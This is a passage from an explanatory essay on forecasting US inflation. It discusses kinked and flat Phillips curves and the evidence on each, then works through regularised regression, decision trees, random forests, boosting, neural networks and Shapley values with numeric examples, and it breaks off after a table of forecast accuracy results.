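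The kinked curve is exactly right because the forecaster gave it the right shape and one tight year was enough to estimate the upper slope. But relying on one year is risky. If a supply shock had added a percentage point to inflation that year, raising it to 4.5%, the estimated upper slope would have been 2.5 instead of 1.5, and the forecast would have been 7%.

The real data also contain few periods when vacancies outnumbered jobseekers. Michaillat and Saez find only three since 1960: the Vietnam War, the third quarter of 2018 to the first quarter of 2020, and mid-2021 to the end of their data in 2024. For a model fitted in early 2021 to the previous thirty years, the data would have included only the second period, which was mild, with unemployment just 0.2 points below full employment at the start of 2020. Data that go back to 1960 include the boom of the late 1960s, but also the 1970s,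 when inflation behaved very differently.

### Large shocks

Changing a price uses up staff time and customers' goodwill, so firms put up with prices that are slightly wrong. In many models, a fixed share of firms changes prices each quarter, whatever happens to costs. In models of state-dependent pricing, firms change a price once it is far enough from the one they want to charge, so more firms change prices after a large shock.

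For example, suppose each firm changes its price only when the ideal price is more than 5% away from the current one. At first, firms' ideal prices are spread evenly between 5% below and 5% above their current prices. Then costs rise, which raises every ideal price by the same percentage.

| Rise in costs | Firms that raise prices | Their average increase | Rise in the price level |
|---|---|---|---|
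| 1% | 10% | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| 5% | 50% | 7.5% | 3.75% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

A cost increase ten times as large raises the price level eighteen times as much. A linear equation with a term for energy prices can't reproduce this, because it gives the larger shock exactly ten times the effect of the smaller one.

The same mechanism can make the Phillips curve steeper. A restaurant that reprints its menu because energy costs have risen will also raise prices to cover any recent wage increase, which it might otherwise have absorbed for several more months. Slack therefore affects inflation more just after a big shock, even if the labour market has not changed.

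*The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve* (2026), a paper on the euro area, describes recent models by Blanco and colleagues, Cavallo and colleagues, and Gasteiger and Grimaud in which the share of firms that change prices rises with cost shocks or with inflation itself. *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (Hazell, Herreño and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that US firms changed prices about 40% less often as inflation fell after the early 1980s. If this mechanism is important, a forecasting model needs to include the size of recent shocks and let the weight on slack vary with it.

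### Effects that depend on other conditions

A linear equation adds up the separate effects of its predictors. The effect of one can depend on the level of another only if the forecaster adds a term for that pair. With a hundred predictors there are 4,950 pairs, so forecasters rarely try. Decision trees can find such combinations without the forecaster specifying them, because each split applies only to the observations that earlier splits have put in the same group.

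Madeiros and colleagues suggest several conditions that could matter, including uncertainty and the zero lower bound. A firm that finds it expensive to dismiss workers will delay hiring when it is unsure about future demand, so employment, and through it inflation, responds less to interest rates in uncertain times. At the zero lower bound, the Federal Reserve has cut its interest rate to about zero and can't cut much further. Normally it can respond to a rise in unemployment by cutting rates, which helps keep inflation from falling. Without that tool, the same rise in unemployment could be followed by a larger fall in inflation.

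Housing credit could have similar effects. Households borrow against their homes, so a fall in house prices reduces what they can borrow and spend, and the damage is greater when they already have large debts. These mechanisms are plausible, but Medeiros and colleagues do not estimate them separately. Their evidence is indirect, since it shows only that their random forest's advantage was larger in recessions and in periods of high uncertainty.

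Benigno and Eggertsson have more direct evidence that the effect of supply shocks on inflation depends on the labour market. When they let their regression's coefficients change each quarter, this effect rose from near zero to 0.18 once the labour market became tight. Their theory predicts this, because firms short of workers pass on more of a cost increase.

The effect of an oil shortage on prices also depends on how much oil is in storage. Stocks normally cushion a fall in supply, so prices move little at first, but the same shortfall has a much larger effect when stocks are nearly exhausted. Baumeister, Clark and Huber (2026), in *Fueling Inflation Risks*, study the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz with a model of the oil market and Phillips curves for energy, food and core PCE inflation. They build the curves from hundreds of small decision trees, without specifying in advance where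 a relationship bends. In their central projection, headline PCE inflation peaks at nearly 4.8% in December 2026. This is a scenario in which world oil stocks fall to a record low by the end of June and stay there for a year, so it doesn't test the model's forecasting accuracy.

### A slope that drifts

The slope may also change gradually. Hazell, Herreño and colleagues reproduce a calculation by Stock and Watson that relates the change in inflation over a year to the unemployment gap. Each extra point of unemployment went with a fall in inflation of 0.67 points in 1960–1983 and 0.03 points in 2000–2019.

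Less frequent price changes could explain part of the weak measured link between slack and inflation. Better monetary policy could explain more, since it can hide the effect of slack in the data. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, distinguishes a fitted relationship, which describes the data in a sample, from a structural slope, which would survive a change in policy. A forecaster needs only the fitted relationship, but can rely on it only while policy stays much the same.

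Gagnon and Collins (2019), in *Low Inflation Bends the Phillips Curve*, showed that a fixed but bent curve fits the US data as well as one whose slope fell around the late 1990s. They argue that the curve bends when inflation is low, and that the economy had spent most of the previous twenty years on its flat part. The Boston Fed's summary of *Inflation Expectations and Nonlinearities in the Phillips Curve* uses a similar argument to explain why inflation fell so little after the 2008 recession. On a bent curve, a further rise in unemployment has little effect on inflation when unemployment is already high.

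In the next boom, low unemployment will add little to inflation if the slope has fallen for good, but could add a lot if the curve is bent. If the slope drifts, a forecaster should give less weight to old data, for instance by using a rolling window. If the bend is fixed, old data are valuable because they may contain the only examples of the steep part, and a rolling window eventually drops them.

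### Imperfect measures

A linear model can also miss something because its predictors are poor. If a forecaster uses one proxy for slack and one for expected inflation, the errors in those proxies carry into the forecast.

Suppose the true unemployment gap has a variance of 1, and the measured gap equals the true gap plus an unrelated error, also with a variance of 1. The slope estimated from the measured gap will be only half the true slope, because half the variance in the predictor is noise. If the forecaster instead averages ten measures of slack, each with an independent error of that size, the variance of the error falls to 0.1 and the estimated slope rises to 91% of the true slope.

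Averaging works less well when the measures share some of their errors. If half of each error's variance comes from a source common to all ten, the variance of the average error falls only to 0.55, and the estimated slope is 65% of the true one. Adding another hundred measures would hardly help. Averaging out errors is a reason to use many predictors, but not to use a nonlinear model, since a linear index like Stock and Watson's also does it.

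A single proxy for slack could be very misleading during the pandemic. Michaillat and Saez estimate the full-employment rate of unemployment as the square root of the product of the unemployment and vacancy rates. Their estimate jumped from 4.0% to 6.7% between the first and second quarters of 2020. It was still about 5.0% in the second quarter of 2022, when unemployment was 3.5%, so the unemployment gap was −1.5 points. A forecaster who still used 4.0% would have measured the gap as −0.5 points. If the coefficient on the gap were −0.4, the gap would have added 0.2 points to the inflation forecast instead of 0.6.

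A Phillips curve that measures slack by unemployment alone can miss information in vacancy data. Michaillat and Saez cite work by Barnichon, Shapiro and a co-author that found that labor market tightness, the ratio of vacancies to unemployment, forecast inflation better than unemployment alone, especially in the pandemic years. Some neural networks estimate slack from many data series while fitting the Phillips curve.

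Expected inflation is just as hard to measure. Surveys of households, surveys of professional forecasters and financial market prices can imply quite different rates, and in 2021 the choice of measure determined whether the Phillips curve seemed to have changed.

### The case for a flat curve

Hazell, Herreño and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that the slope has always been small. They used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' individual price records to calculate inflation in each US state from 1978 to 2018 for goods and services that people buy locally, such as restaurant meals. They then tested whether states with higher unemployment had lower inflation a year later.

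Comparing states solves two problems. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it can't offset a slump in Texas alone. When people's expectations of long-run inflation change, they change in every state at about the same time, so the change cancels out in a comparison between states. The table shows how many percentage points lower inflation was for each extra percentage point of unemployment a year earlier.

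| Comparison | 1978–1990 | 1991–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Including movements common to all states | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Only differences between states | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The first row suggests that the curve almost disappeared after 1990. The second shows much less flattening, and the change is not statistically significant. Hazell, Herreño and colleagues conclude that expectations changed more than the curve did. When the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates sharply in the early 1980s, unemployment rose and people also came to expect much lower long-run inflation. In national data, the whole fall in inflation looks like an effect of unemployment. But long-run expectations fell by about four percentage points between 1981 and 1986, which accounts for around two thirds of the fall in core inflation.

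As Benigno and Eggertsson point out, these results provide little evidence about very tight labour markets, because vacancies outnumbered jobseekers nationally in only the last two quarters of the sample. They also cite Cerrato and Gitti, who compared metropolitan areas and found that the slope tripled after the pandemic. In addition, a slope estimated from differences between states equals the national slope only under the assumptions of a particular economic model.

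Beaudry, Hou and Portier (2024), in *The Dominant Role of Expectations and Broad-Based Supply Shocks in Driving Inflation*, tested whether the flat curve still held during the surge. They used a fixed slope based on the state-level estimates, along with households' year-ahead inflation expectations from the University of Michigan's survey of consumers. If the curve had become steeper, its errors should have been largest when the labour market was tightest. They found no significant relationship between the errors and the unemployment gap in 2008–2023, whether they fitted a straight line or a cubic curve.

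The equation's typical error for core inflation fell from 0.32 points a quarter in 1968–2007 to 0.26 after 2008. For headline inflation, it rose from 0.32 to 0.53, though the equation has no term for energy prices.

Beaudry, Hou and Portier argue that inflation surged because households expected it to. In their view, people infer the general rate of inflation from the prices they notice. People treat a rise in petrol prices alone as a one-off, but when many kinds of goods become more expensive together, they conclude that inflation has risen, and their expectations then push up inflation itself. On this account, the supply disruptions of 2021 had a large and lasting effect because they affected many sectors at once.

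The result depends heavily on the measure of expectations. Jonathon Hazell, who led the state-level study, repeated the exercise for PCE inflation in his *Comment on "The Dominant Role of Expectations and Broad-Based Supply Shocks"* (2024). He fitted a linear Phillips curve to data up to early 2020 and used it to predict inflation in the following years. The predictions were close to actual inflation when he used household expectations, but about two percentage points too low throughout 2021 when he used expectations from professional forecasters, financial markets, the Cleveland Fed's index or past inflation. Benigno and Eggertsson used the Cleveland Fed's measure and the professional forecasters, which Hazell sees as one source of the disagreement.

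There is good reason to prefer household expectations, since firms set prices and most firms are run by people who don't hire professional forecasters. Beaudry, Hou and Portier report a correlation of 0.93 between the expectations of households and firms since 2018, when the Cleveland Fed's survey of firms began. But their test, like Hazell's, uses expectations as they stood in each quarter of the surge. A forecaster in early 2021 did not know that households would soon expect much higher inflation. Households may also have raised their expectations because prices were already rising. So the flat curve, like Benigno and Eggertsson's kinked curve, explains the surge in hindsight better than it could have forecast it.

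Demand could have caused the inflation surge even if the curve is flat. Hazell calculates that the two US stimulus packages of late 2020 and early 2021, worth 13% of a year's GDP, could have added 2.2 points to inflation with a small slope, if their effect on spending was large and lasting. Chodorow-Reich (2024), in another comment on the paper, accepts that supply shocks can move expectations but doubts that they were the main cause of the surge.

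In a later paper, *On the Fragility of the Nonlinear Phillips Curve View of Recent Inflation* (2025), Beaudry, Hou and Portier looked for a bend in the curve using both city-level and national data. They concluded that the evidence for one is "very fragile" and may come from poor controls for expected inflation. Duffy and Mavroeidis's test has the same weakness because it leaves out expectations.

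### Telling the accounts apart

The surge alone can't settle the dispute because a labour shortage, supply disruptions, fiscal stimulus and rising household expectations all occurred within about two years. Periods in which only some of these happened are more informative. Benigno and Eggertsson argue that the 1960s were such a period, since expectations and supply conditions were fairly stable while demand grew strongly, and inflation rose once vacancies outnumbered jobseekers. This is good evidence that the curve has a steep section, though it comes from a single episode sixty years ago.

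The opposite case would be a broad supply shock when workers are plentiful. A sharp rise in both household expectations and core inflation would then favour Beaudry, Hou and Portier's explanation, while little change in core inflation would favour a kinked Phillips curve.

City-level data offer many more observations, because some cities are short of workers when others are not. But comparing cities requires a measure of expected inflation for each one, because households in a city with a labour shortage may also expect higher inflation there. Individual price records could also help. State-dependent pricing implies that firms change prices more often after any large cost shock, even if the labour market is slack. A kink caused by labour shortages implies that wages and the prices of labour-intensive services should rise fastest where vacancies are highest.

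Benigno and Eggertsson placed the kink at one vacancy per jobseeker after seeing the inflation surge. The most useful test for forecasting is to fix the kink and the slopes at their current estimates and see how well the curve forecasts inflation in the next tight labour market. Researchers can test the flat curve the same way, provided they also forecast household expectations instead of waiting for the survey results.

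## How does a machine-learning model produce an inflation forecast?

The kinked curve in the previous section's example was exactly right because the forecaster already knew its shape. A machine-learning model estimates the shape from the data as well. In the notation of Madeiros and colleagues, every method in this section has the form

πₜ₊ₕ = Gₕ(xₜ) + error

Here xₜ is the list of everything the forecaster uses in month t, such as recent inflation, unemployment, interest rates and housing starts, and Gₕ is the rule that turns the list into a forecast. A forecasting Phillips curve is a special case in which the list has two entries, inflation and the unemployment gap, and the rule multiplies each by a fixed number and adds the results to a constant.

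The subscript h means that each horizon has its own rule, so forecasting one to twelve months ahead requires twelve fitted models. The alternative is to forecast every predictor one month ahead, feed those forecasts into a one-month model, and repeat, but then errors in a hundred other series build up in the inflation forecast. Medeiros and colleagues refitted their models for each of 312 forecast months, which made 3,744 random forests in total.

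### Too many predictors

Medeiros and colleagues took 122 US economic series from FRED-MD, the St. Louis Fed's monthly database, and added four indexes that summarise the series' common movements. They used the four most recent values of each series and index, plus four of inflation itself, as 508 candidate predictors. To forecast inflation twelve months ahead in 2001–2015, they had about 475 months of data for fitting a model.

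Ordinary regression can't estimate 508 coefficients from 475 months. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit those months perfectly, and they give different forecasts for the next one. Problems begin well before that point, because every coefficient picks up some of the noise in the data. If the true relationship is linear and the months are independent, the expected squared forecast error of a regression with K predictors and n months is (n − 1) / (n − K − 1) times the variance of the noise. With 475 months, this gives:

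| Number of predictors | RMSE relative to the noise alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 1.13 |
| 250 | 1.45 |
| 400 | 2.53 |
| 508 | No unique estimate |

A hundred predictors therefore have to explain a good deal of the variation in inflation to offset the 13% they add to the RMSE. Neighbouring months of economic data are similar, so 475 months contain less information than the 475 independent observations this calculation assumes. Regularisation is any technique that limits how much a model fits noise, and each method below has its own.

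### Ridge and lasso

Ridge regression and the lasso keep the linear equation but add a penalty for large coefficients. Ordinary regression minimises only the sum of squared errors. The other two minimise

ridge: sum of squared errors + λ × (sum of the squared coefficients)

lasso: sum of squared errors + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

The forecaster chooses λ, the weight on the penalty. When λ is zero, both methods are ordinary regression. When it is very large, all the coefficients are close to or equal to zero, so the forecast is just average inflation. The forecaster rescales every predictor to the same variance before fitting the model, because otherwise the penalty would depend on whether payrolls are in thousands or millions.

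If the predictors are uncorrelated and there are 400 months of data, the ridge penalty multiplies each ordinary least-squares estimate by 400 / (400 + λ). The lasso penalty moves each estimate towards zero by λ / 800, and sets it to zero if its absolute value is smaller than that.

| Ordinary estimate | Ridge, λ = 400 | Lasso, λ = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0 |

If the noise has a variance of one, the standard error of each estimate is 0.05. The smaller coefficient could easily be due to chance, and the lasso drops it. Ridge keeps every predictor but shrinks its weight, which works well when many series each carry a little information.

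Ridge and the lasso also treat near-duplicate series differently, and FRED-MD has many. Suppose two series are almost identical and their coefficients should add up to 0.4. The ridge penalty is 0.16λ if one series gets all the weight and 0.08λ if the two share it equally, so ridge splits the weight. The lasso penalty is 0.4λ either way, and the lasso tends to keep whichever series happens to fit slightly better. A small change in the data can then change which series it keeps without much effect on the forecast.

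The elastic net mixes the lasso and ridge penalties, which are weighted equally both by Agyekum and Obese and by Madeiros and colleagues. The adaptive lasso runs in two stages, and the second penalises a predictor less if its first-stage coefficient was large. In Madeiros and colleagues' version with 400 months of data, a first-stage coefficient of 0.4 gets a penalty weight of 2.2. A predictor that the first stage dropped gets a weight of 20, so it can return only if it improves the fit a lot.

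Madeiros and colleagues set λ for the lasso family using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra predictor. Agyekum and Obese fixed λ at 0.1 in advance for their elastic net.

### Growing a tree by hand

A regression tree, like the decision tree in the previous section, forecasts the average outcome of a group of similar past years. These six invented years show how the algorithm picks the groups:

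| Unemployment gap | −2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation a year later (%) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

To grow the tree, try every place to cut the years into two groups, forecast each group's average, and add up the squared errors.

| Cut between gaps of | Group averages | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| −2 and −1 | 6 and 3 | 10 |
| −1 and 1 | 5 and 2 | 4 |
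| 1 and 2 | 4.5 and 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 and 1 | 10 |

The best cut is between −1 and 1. By convention the tree cuts halfway, at zero, so it forecasts 5% for any negative gap and 2% for any positive one. The two final groups are called the tree's leaves.

The same procedure can cut each leaf again. If it continues as far as it can, every year gets its own leaf except the two with a gap of −1, which share one. The sum of squared errors falls to 0.5, but each forecast is now based on only one or two years' inflation, including the noise. Limiting the tree's depth or setting a minimum leaf size prevents this.

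With several predictors, the algorithm tests every cut on every predictor. For 508 predictors and 475 months, the first cut alone has about 240,000 candidates, and some will fit well by chance. Each later cut applies only within one leaf, so the tree combines conditions. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020) describes a finished tree as a linear regression on yes-or-no variables and their combinations.

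The same paper calls tree fitting unstable as well as prone to overfitting. In the six-year example, raising inflation in the fourth year from 3% to 3.5% moves the best cut to between 1 and 2, and the forecast for a gap of 1 jumps from 2% to 4.6%. The forecast from a straight line fitted to the same years rises only from 2.88% to 2.97%.

### Random forests

A random forest reduces this instability by averaging many different trees. Madeiros and colleagues built theirs as follows:

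1. Draw blocks of consecutive months at random from the data, allowing repeats, until the new data set is as long as the original.
2. Grow a tree on it. At each cut, pick a third of the predictors at random and consider only those.
3. Stop cutting when the leaves are down to five months.
4. Do this 500 times and average the 500 forecasts.

Resampling makes the trees differ because each data set leaves out some months and repeats others. Months are drawn in blocks because inflation changes slowly. If they were drawn one at a time, a missing month would usually have a near-identical neighbour in the sample, and all the trees would be trained on much the same history. With blocks, some trees are trained without a whole episode, such as an oil shock, so the averaged forecast depends less on any single episode.

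The random choice of predictors has a similar purpose. Without it, most trees would split first on the same strong predictor, probably recent inflation, and would make similar errors. Suppose sampling noise gives each tree's forecast a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the correlation between any two trees' forecasts is 0.5, the average of 500 trees has a standard deviation of 0.71 points. If the correlation is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.45 points. Adding thousands more trees would hardly lower either figure, so reducing the correlation between trees helps more than adding trees.

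Averaging also smooths the steps. If 60% of the trees cut at zero and forecast 2% for a gap of 1, and the other 40% cut at a higher value and forecast 4.6%, the forest forecasts about 3%.

A forest's forecast is a weighted average of past inflation outcomes. A past month gets weight each time it shares a leaf with the current month, so the months with the most similar conditions get the largest weights. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) uses these weights to assign probabilities to a range of outcomes. Suppose half the weight falls on months followed by 2% inflation, 30% on months followed by 3%, and 20% on months followed by 6%. The average forecast is 3.1%, and the model gives a 20% chance of 6% inflation.

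### Gradient boosting

Boosting also combines many trees, but it grows them one after another and fits each to the errors left by the earlier trees. For the six years above, boosting starts from average inflation, 3.5%, which leaves errors of 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. A tree with one cut, fitted to these errors, splits at zero and has leaves of +1.5 and −1.5.

Boosting adds only a small fraction of each correction, called the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the forecasts after the first tree are 3.65% for negative gaps and 3.35% for positive ones. Each later tree fits the errors that remain. After three rounds, the forecasts are 3.91% and 3.09%. In the fourth round, a cut between gaps of 1 and 2 removes more of the remaining error than another cut at zero, so the forecast has three levels: 3.99%, 3.17% and 2.93%. Over many rounds, the forecasts approach the downward slope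 in the data.

If the rounds continue for long enough, boosting fits the noise too. Adding trees to a forest does not cause this problem, because it only makes the forest's average more stable. To limit overfitting in boosting, modellers use trees with few cuts, a low learning rate and a limited number of rounds, and they often fit each tree to a random subset of the data. Agyekum and Obese used 150 rounds, a learning rate of 0.05 and trees with at most two levels of cuts, so each tree combines at most two conditions for any forecast.

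Both kinds of tree model are inefficient when the true relationship is a straight line. In the six years, a line needs two estimated numbers and leaves a sum of squared errors of 0.74. The tree with one cut needs three (the position of the cut and two averages) and leaves a sum of 4. Goulet Coulombe (2026) argues in *LGB+* that this is a common reason forests lose to simple autoregressions in macroeconomic data, where samples are small and much of what is predictable is linear.

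His remedy is to fit two candidates in each round of boosting, a small tree and a straight line in the single predictor most correlated with the remaining errors. The procedure compares them on data that neither was fitted to and adds a fraction of the better one to the model. If a relationship is linear, the procedure picks the line in most rounds, and the trees fit only what is left. When it picks lines repeatedly, the result is close to a lasso, with more shrinkage the earlier it stops.

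### Forecasts outside the range of past inflation

Suppose the unemployment gap falls to −4, lower than in any of the six years. The tree forecasts 5%, as it does for every negative gap. A line fitted to the same years is

inflation = 3.81 − 0.93 × gap

which gives 7.5%. More cuts could raise the tree's forecast to 6%, the highest inflation in the data, but no further. A random forest has the same limit, as in the previous section's example.

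Boosting adds trees together instead of averaging them, so its forecasts aren't guaranteed to stay within this limit, but in practice they seem to. In *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) trained boosted trees on the monthly spending of individual customers in an online marketplace and used them to forecast the marketplace's total. The forecasts were 30 to 50 times too low. In 48 related tests, no forecast exceeded 95% of the largest value in the training data. The jump from one customer's spending to the marketplace's total is far larger than any jump in inflation, but the mechanism is the same.

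The limit helps when a predictor takes an extreme value and inflation does not move with it. In the second quarter of 2020, for example, the unemployment gap was 6.4 points and PCE inflation was about 0.6%. For that gap, the line above gives −2.1% and the tree gives 2%. The line's error is about twice the tree's because the line extends a slope estimated from small gaps to a very large one.

A random forest forecasts inflation by averaging past outcomes, so its forecasts tend to be too low when inflation reaches new highs. Near the peak of the 2021–2022 surge, twelve-month CPI inflation was 8.56%. Agyekum and Obese's random forest forecast 7.29% for three months later, but inflation rose to 8.98%. Their data began in 2000, so the only comparable months were the latest few. Each leaf had to contain at least five months, so the forest could only average the recent peak with lower rates. A forest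 fitted to data from the 1960s onwards can forecast higher rates because its data include the inflation of the 1970s, but it will use those outcomes only if current conditions look similar.

Forecasters can raise the ceiling by fitting the tree to the change in inflation and adding the result to the current rate. The limit then applies to the change. If past changes ranged from −3 to +3 points and inflation is 8.5%, the forecast can be anything from 5.5% to 11.5%. This method works badly when inflation soon returns to a stable average, because every forecast starts from the current rate. Islam and Mohammed found that a similar method, forecasting changes from the same season a year earlier, prevented the failure in their data. They also tried leaves that contain a small linear equation instead of an average, which helped only partly and inconsistently.

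### Feed-forward networks

A neural network builds its forecast from many units called nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. Most recent networks use the function max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a feed-forward network, the first layer of nodes takes the predictors as inputs, and each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before. The forecast is a weighted sum of the last layer's outputs.

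Two nodes are enough for the previous section's kinked curve, in which inflation rises by 0.2 points per unit of tightness x below zero and 1.5 points above:

node 1 = max(0, x)

node 2 = max(0, −x)

forecast = 2 + 1.5 × node 1 − 0.2 × node 2

At x = 2, the nodes equal 2 and 0, and the forecast is 5%. At x = −3, they equal 0 and 3, and the forecast is 1.4%. More nodes add more kinks, and further layers let the kinks in one predictor depend on the value of another. Outside the range of the data, the forecast continues along a straight line, so the network can forecast record inflation, or absurd rates if the last segment is too steep.

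No formula gives the best weights, so the computer finds them by gradient descent. It starts with random weights, calculates how a small change in each one would affect the squared error, moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Suppose a model has a single weight w, its forecast is w × 2, and the actual value is 3. If w starts at 1, the forecast is 2 and the squared error is 1. At that point, raising w lowers the squared error at a rate of 4 per unit, so a step of 0.05 × 4 moves w to 1.2. The forecast becomes 2.4 and the squared error falls to 0.36.

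Neural networks have a great many weights. Medeiros and colleagues tried one with 508 predictors and three layers of 32, 16 and 8 nodes, which has 16,961 weights and constants. Paranhos (2020), in *Predicting Inflation with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used 48 monthly values of each of 118 series, or 5,664 inputs. Her feed-forward network has three layers of 128 nodes and 758,273 weights and constants, more than a thousand for each month of data available to fit it.

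A network of that size could reproduce the past exactly, so everything depends on the restraints. Paranhos used three:

- **Validation.** She fitted networks of different sizes to the earlier part of the data, compared their forecasts for the following years, and kept the size that did best. The same procedure set the number of lags.
- **A limited number of passes through the data.** The weights start close to zero and move in small steps, so a network that stops after a few hundred passes has had less opportunity to fit individual months.
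- **Averaging.** Gradient descent ends in a different place for each set of random starting weights, and the forecasts can differ a lot. Paranhos fitted each network 1,400 times and averaged the results. About 60% of the single networks were significantly less accurate than the average, and almost none were significantly better.

Averaging networks trained from different starting weights makes the forecast more stable, just as averaging trees fitted to resampled data does. However, all 1,400 networks are trained on the same months of data, so the average still reflects whatever was unusual about that period.

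### Networks that read the months in order

A feed-forward network takes all 48 months at once, as separate inputs, and has no built-in information that March comes before April. A recurrent network goes through the months in order and updates a short list of numbers, called its state, after each one. The forecast depends on the state after the last month.

In a simple recurrent network, the effect of an early month on the final state is a product of many factors, one for each month in between. If each factor is 0.8, a month two years back has an effect of 0.8²⁴, or about 0.005, and gradient descent has almost nothing to work with. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reduces this problem by adding a second list of numbers, the cell state c, and three filters, each between 0 and 1:

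cₜ = keep × cₜ₋₁ + add × (new information from month t)

stateₜ = show × tanh(cₜ)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Each month, the network recalculates the three filters from that month's data and the previous state, using weights that it estimates together with its other weights.

Suppose the cell state is 0.8 and the new information is −0.5. In an ordinary month, the filters might be keep = 0.9 and add = 0.1, so the cell state becomes 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67. If the month's data resemble past turning points, the filters might be keep = 0.2 and add = 0.9, so the cell state becomes 0.16 − 0.45 = −0.29. With keep at 0.99 each month, 89% of an old value remains after a year, while with keep at 0.5 almost none does. A network can therefore retain a slow trend for years but discard a passing energy shock within months, if the data contain enough examples to estimate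 the filters.

Paranhos's main LSTM condenses four years of data on 118 series into a state of only two numbers. Its recurrent part uses the same weights in every month, so a longer history adds no parameters. That part has 968 of the model's 51,017 parameters, and nearly all the rest are in the feed-forward layers that turn the two numbers into a forecast. In a version that received price data separately, one of the two numbers had a correlation of 0.53 with the Congressional Budget Office's output gap at the twelve-month horizon, although the model was not trained to measure slack.

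### Dividing a forecast among the predictors

The coefficients of a Phillips curve show how much each predictor adds to a forecast. A forest of 500 trees has no coefficients, so researchers often use Shapley values, which are based on a 1953 method in game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made them popular in machine learning under the name SHAP. Each predictor gets a value, and the values add up to the difference between the forecast and a baseline, usually the model's average forecast.

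Suppose a tree forecasts 5% when unemployment is low and oil prices are rising, and 2% otherwise. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, so the average forecast is 2.75%. This month both hold, and the forecast is 5%. The 2.25 points to divide depend on which condition comes first:

| Order | Unemployment adds | Oil adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, then oil | 0.75 | 1.5 |
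| Oil, then unemployment | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1.125 | 1.125 |

If we know only that unemployment is low, the expected forecast is 3.5%, which gives the first 0.75. Nine predictors can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so software uses shortcuts or a random sample of the orders.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a linear model with the usual shortcut, a predictor's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The example Phillips curve in the first section gave a forecast of 3.39% from inflation of 3.7% and a gap of −0.5. If average inflation is 2.5% and the average gap is 0.5, the average forecast is 2.15%. Inflation then adds 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 points and the gap adds −0.4 × −1.0 = 0.40, which brings the total to 3.39%.

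The calculation becomes ambiguous when predictors are correlated, as most economic series are. To work out the forecast when only unemployment is known, the researcher has to fill in values for the other predictors. One method draws them from their usual range regardless of unemployment, which can create combinations that never occur, such as CPI inflation of 8% with PCE inflation of 1%. The other draws values that normally go with that rate of unemployment. Chen and colleagues show that the second method can give credit to a predictor the model does not contain. Their linear model of mortality left out body mass index, which still received a Shapley value because it is correlated with waist size and blood pressure. They recommend the first method for explaining a model and the second for studying relationships in the data.

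*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that the same forecast can have many different Shapley values, even though the original theory proves that the division is unique once the game has been defined. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another version, which allows for the possibility that one predictor may affect another. The researcher must supply those causal links, since the model cannot.

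Agyekum and Obese's results show that Shapley values can reveal little about causes. They fitted the same random forest twice, once to data as first published and once to revised data, and averaged the size of each predictor's Shapley values over the forest's three-month-ahead forecasts.

| Predictor | First-published data | Revised data |
|---|---|---|
| Current CPI inflation | 0.834 | 0.223 |
| Payroll growth | 0.332 | 0.214 |
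| Unemployment rate | 0.107 | 0.072 |
| PCE inflation | 0.039 | 0.778 |
| Unemployment gap | 0.019 | 0.020 |

PCE inflation rose from sixth place among nine predictors to first, while the forest's RMSE fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. The causes of US inflation were the same in both cases. The two inflation measures move together, so a forest can rely on either one. Agyekum and Obese conclude that first-published PCE figures are too unreliable for a forest to use. But the revisions they report, up to 11 percentage points in a twelve-month rate, are implausibly large for PCE inflation. Their real-time series may combine index levels with different base years, which would make the low ranking the result of a data error.

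The unemployment gap ranks last or nearly last in both columns, but this is weak evidence that slack doesn't affect inflation. The unemployment rate and payroll growth contain much of the same information, so the Shapley values attribute some of the effect of slack to them. Monetary policy can also hide the effect of slack, so the gap could have a small Shapley value in an accurate model even if its true effect is strong.

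## Do random forests and similar models forecast US inflation better, and why?

By the 2010s most forecasters accepted that a good univariate model of US inflation was very hard to beat. The best-known challenge to this view came from Medeiros and colleagues, who compared 21 forecasting methods in a 2021 study in the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* and concluded that the random forest was the most accurate.

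The study used 508 FRED-MD predictors, with data from 1960, to forecast monthly CPI inflation from January 1990 to December 2015, one to twelve months ahead. It also summed the monthly forecasts to predict total inflation over the next three, six and twelve months. None of the 21 methods was a standard Phillips curve, but the predictors included about thirty labour-market series, which many of the methods could have used to measure slack if it helped.

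The table shows each model's RMSE divided by the random walk's for 1990–2015. The random walk uses the latest month's inflation rate as its forecast for any single month, and the total over the last twelve months as its forecast for the twelve-month total.

| Model | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead | Total over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 1.22 |
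| UC-SV | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The random forest beat the random walk, the autoregression and UC-SV at every horizon. All the differences were statistically significant at the 10% level, and most were at the 5% level.

### How large is the gain?

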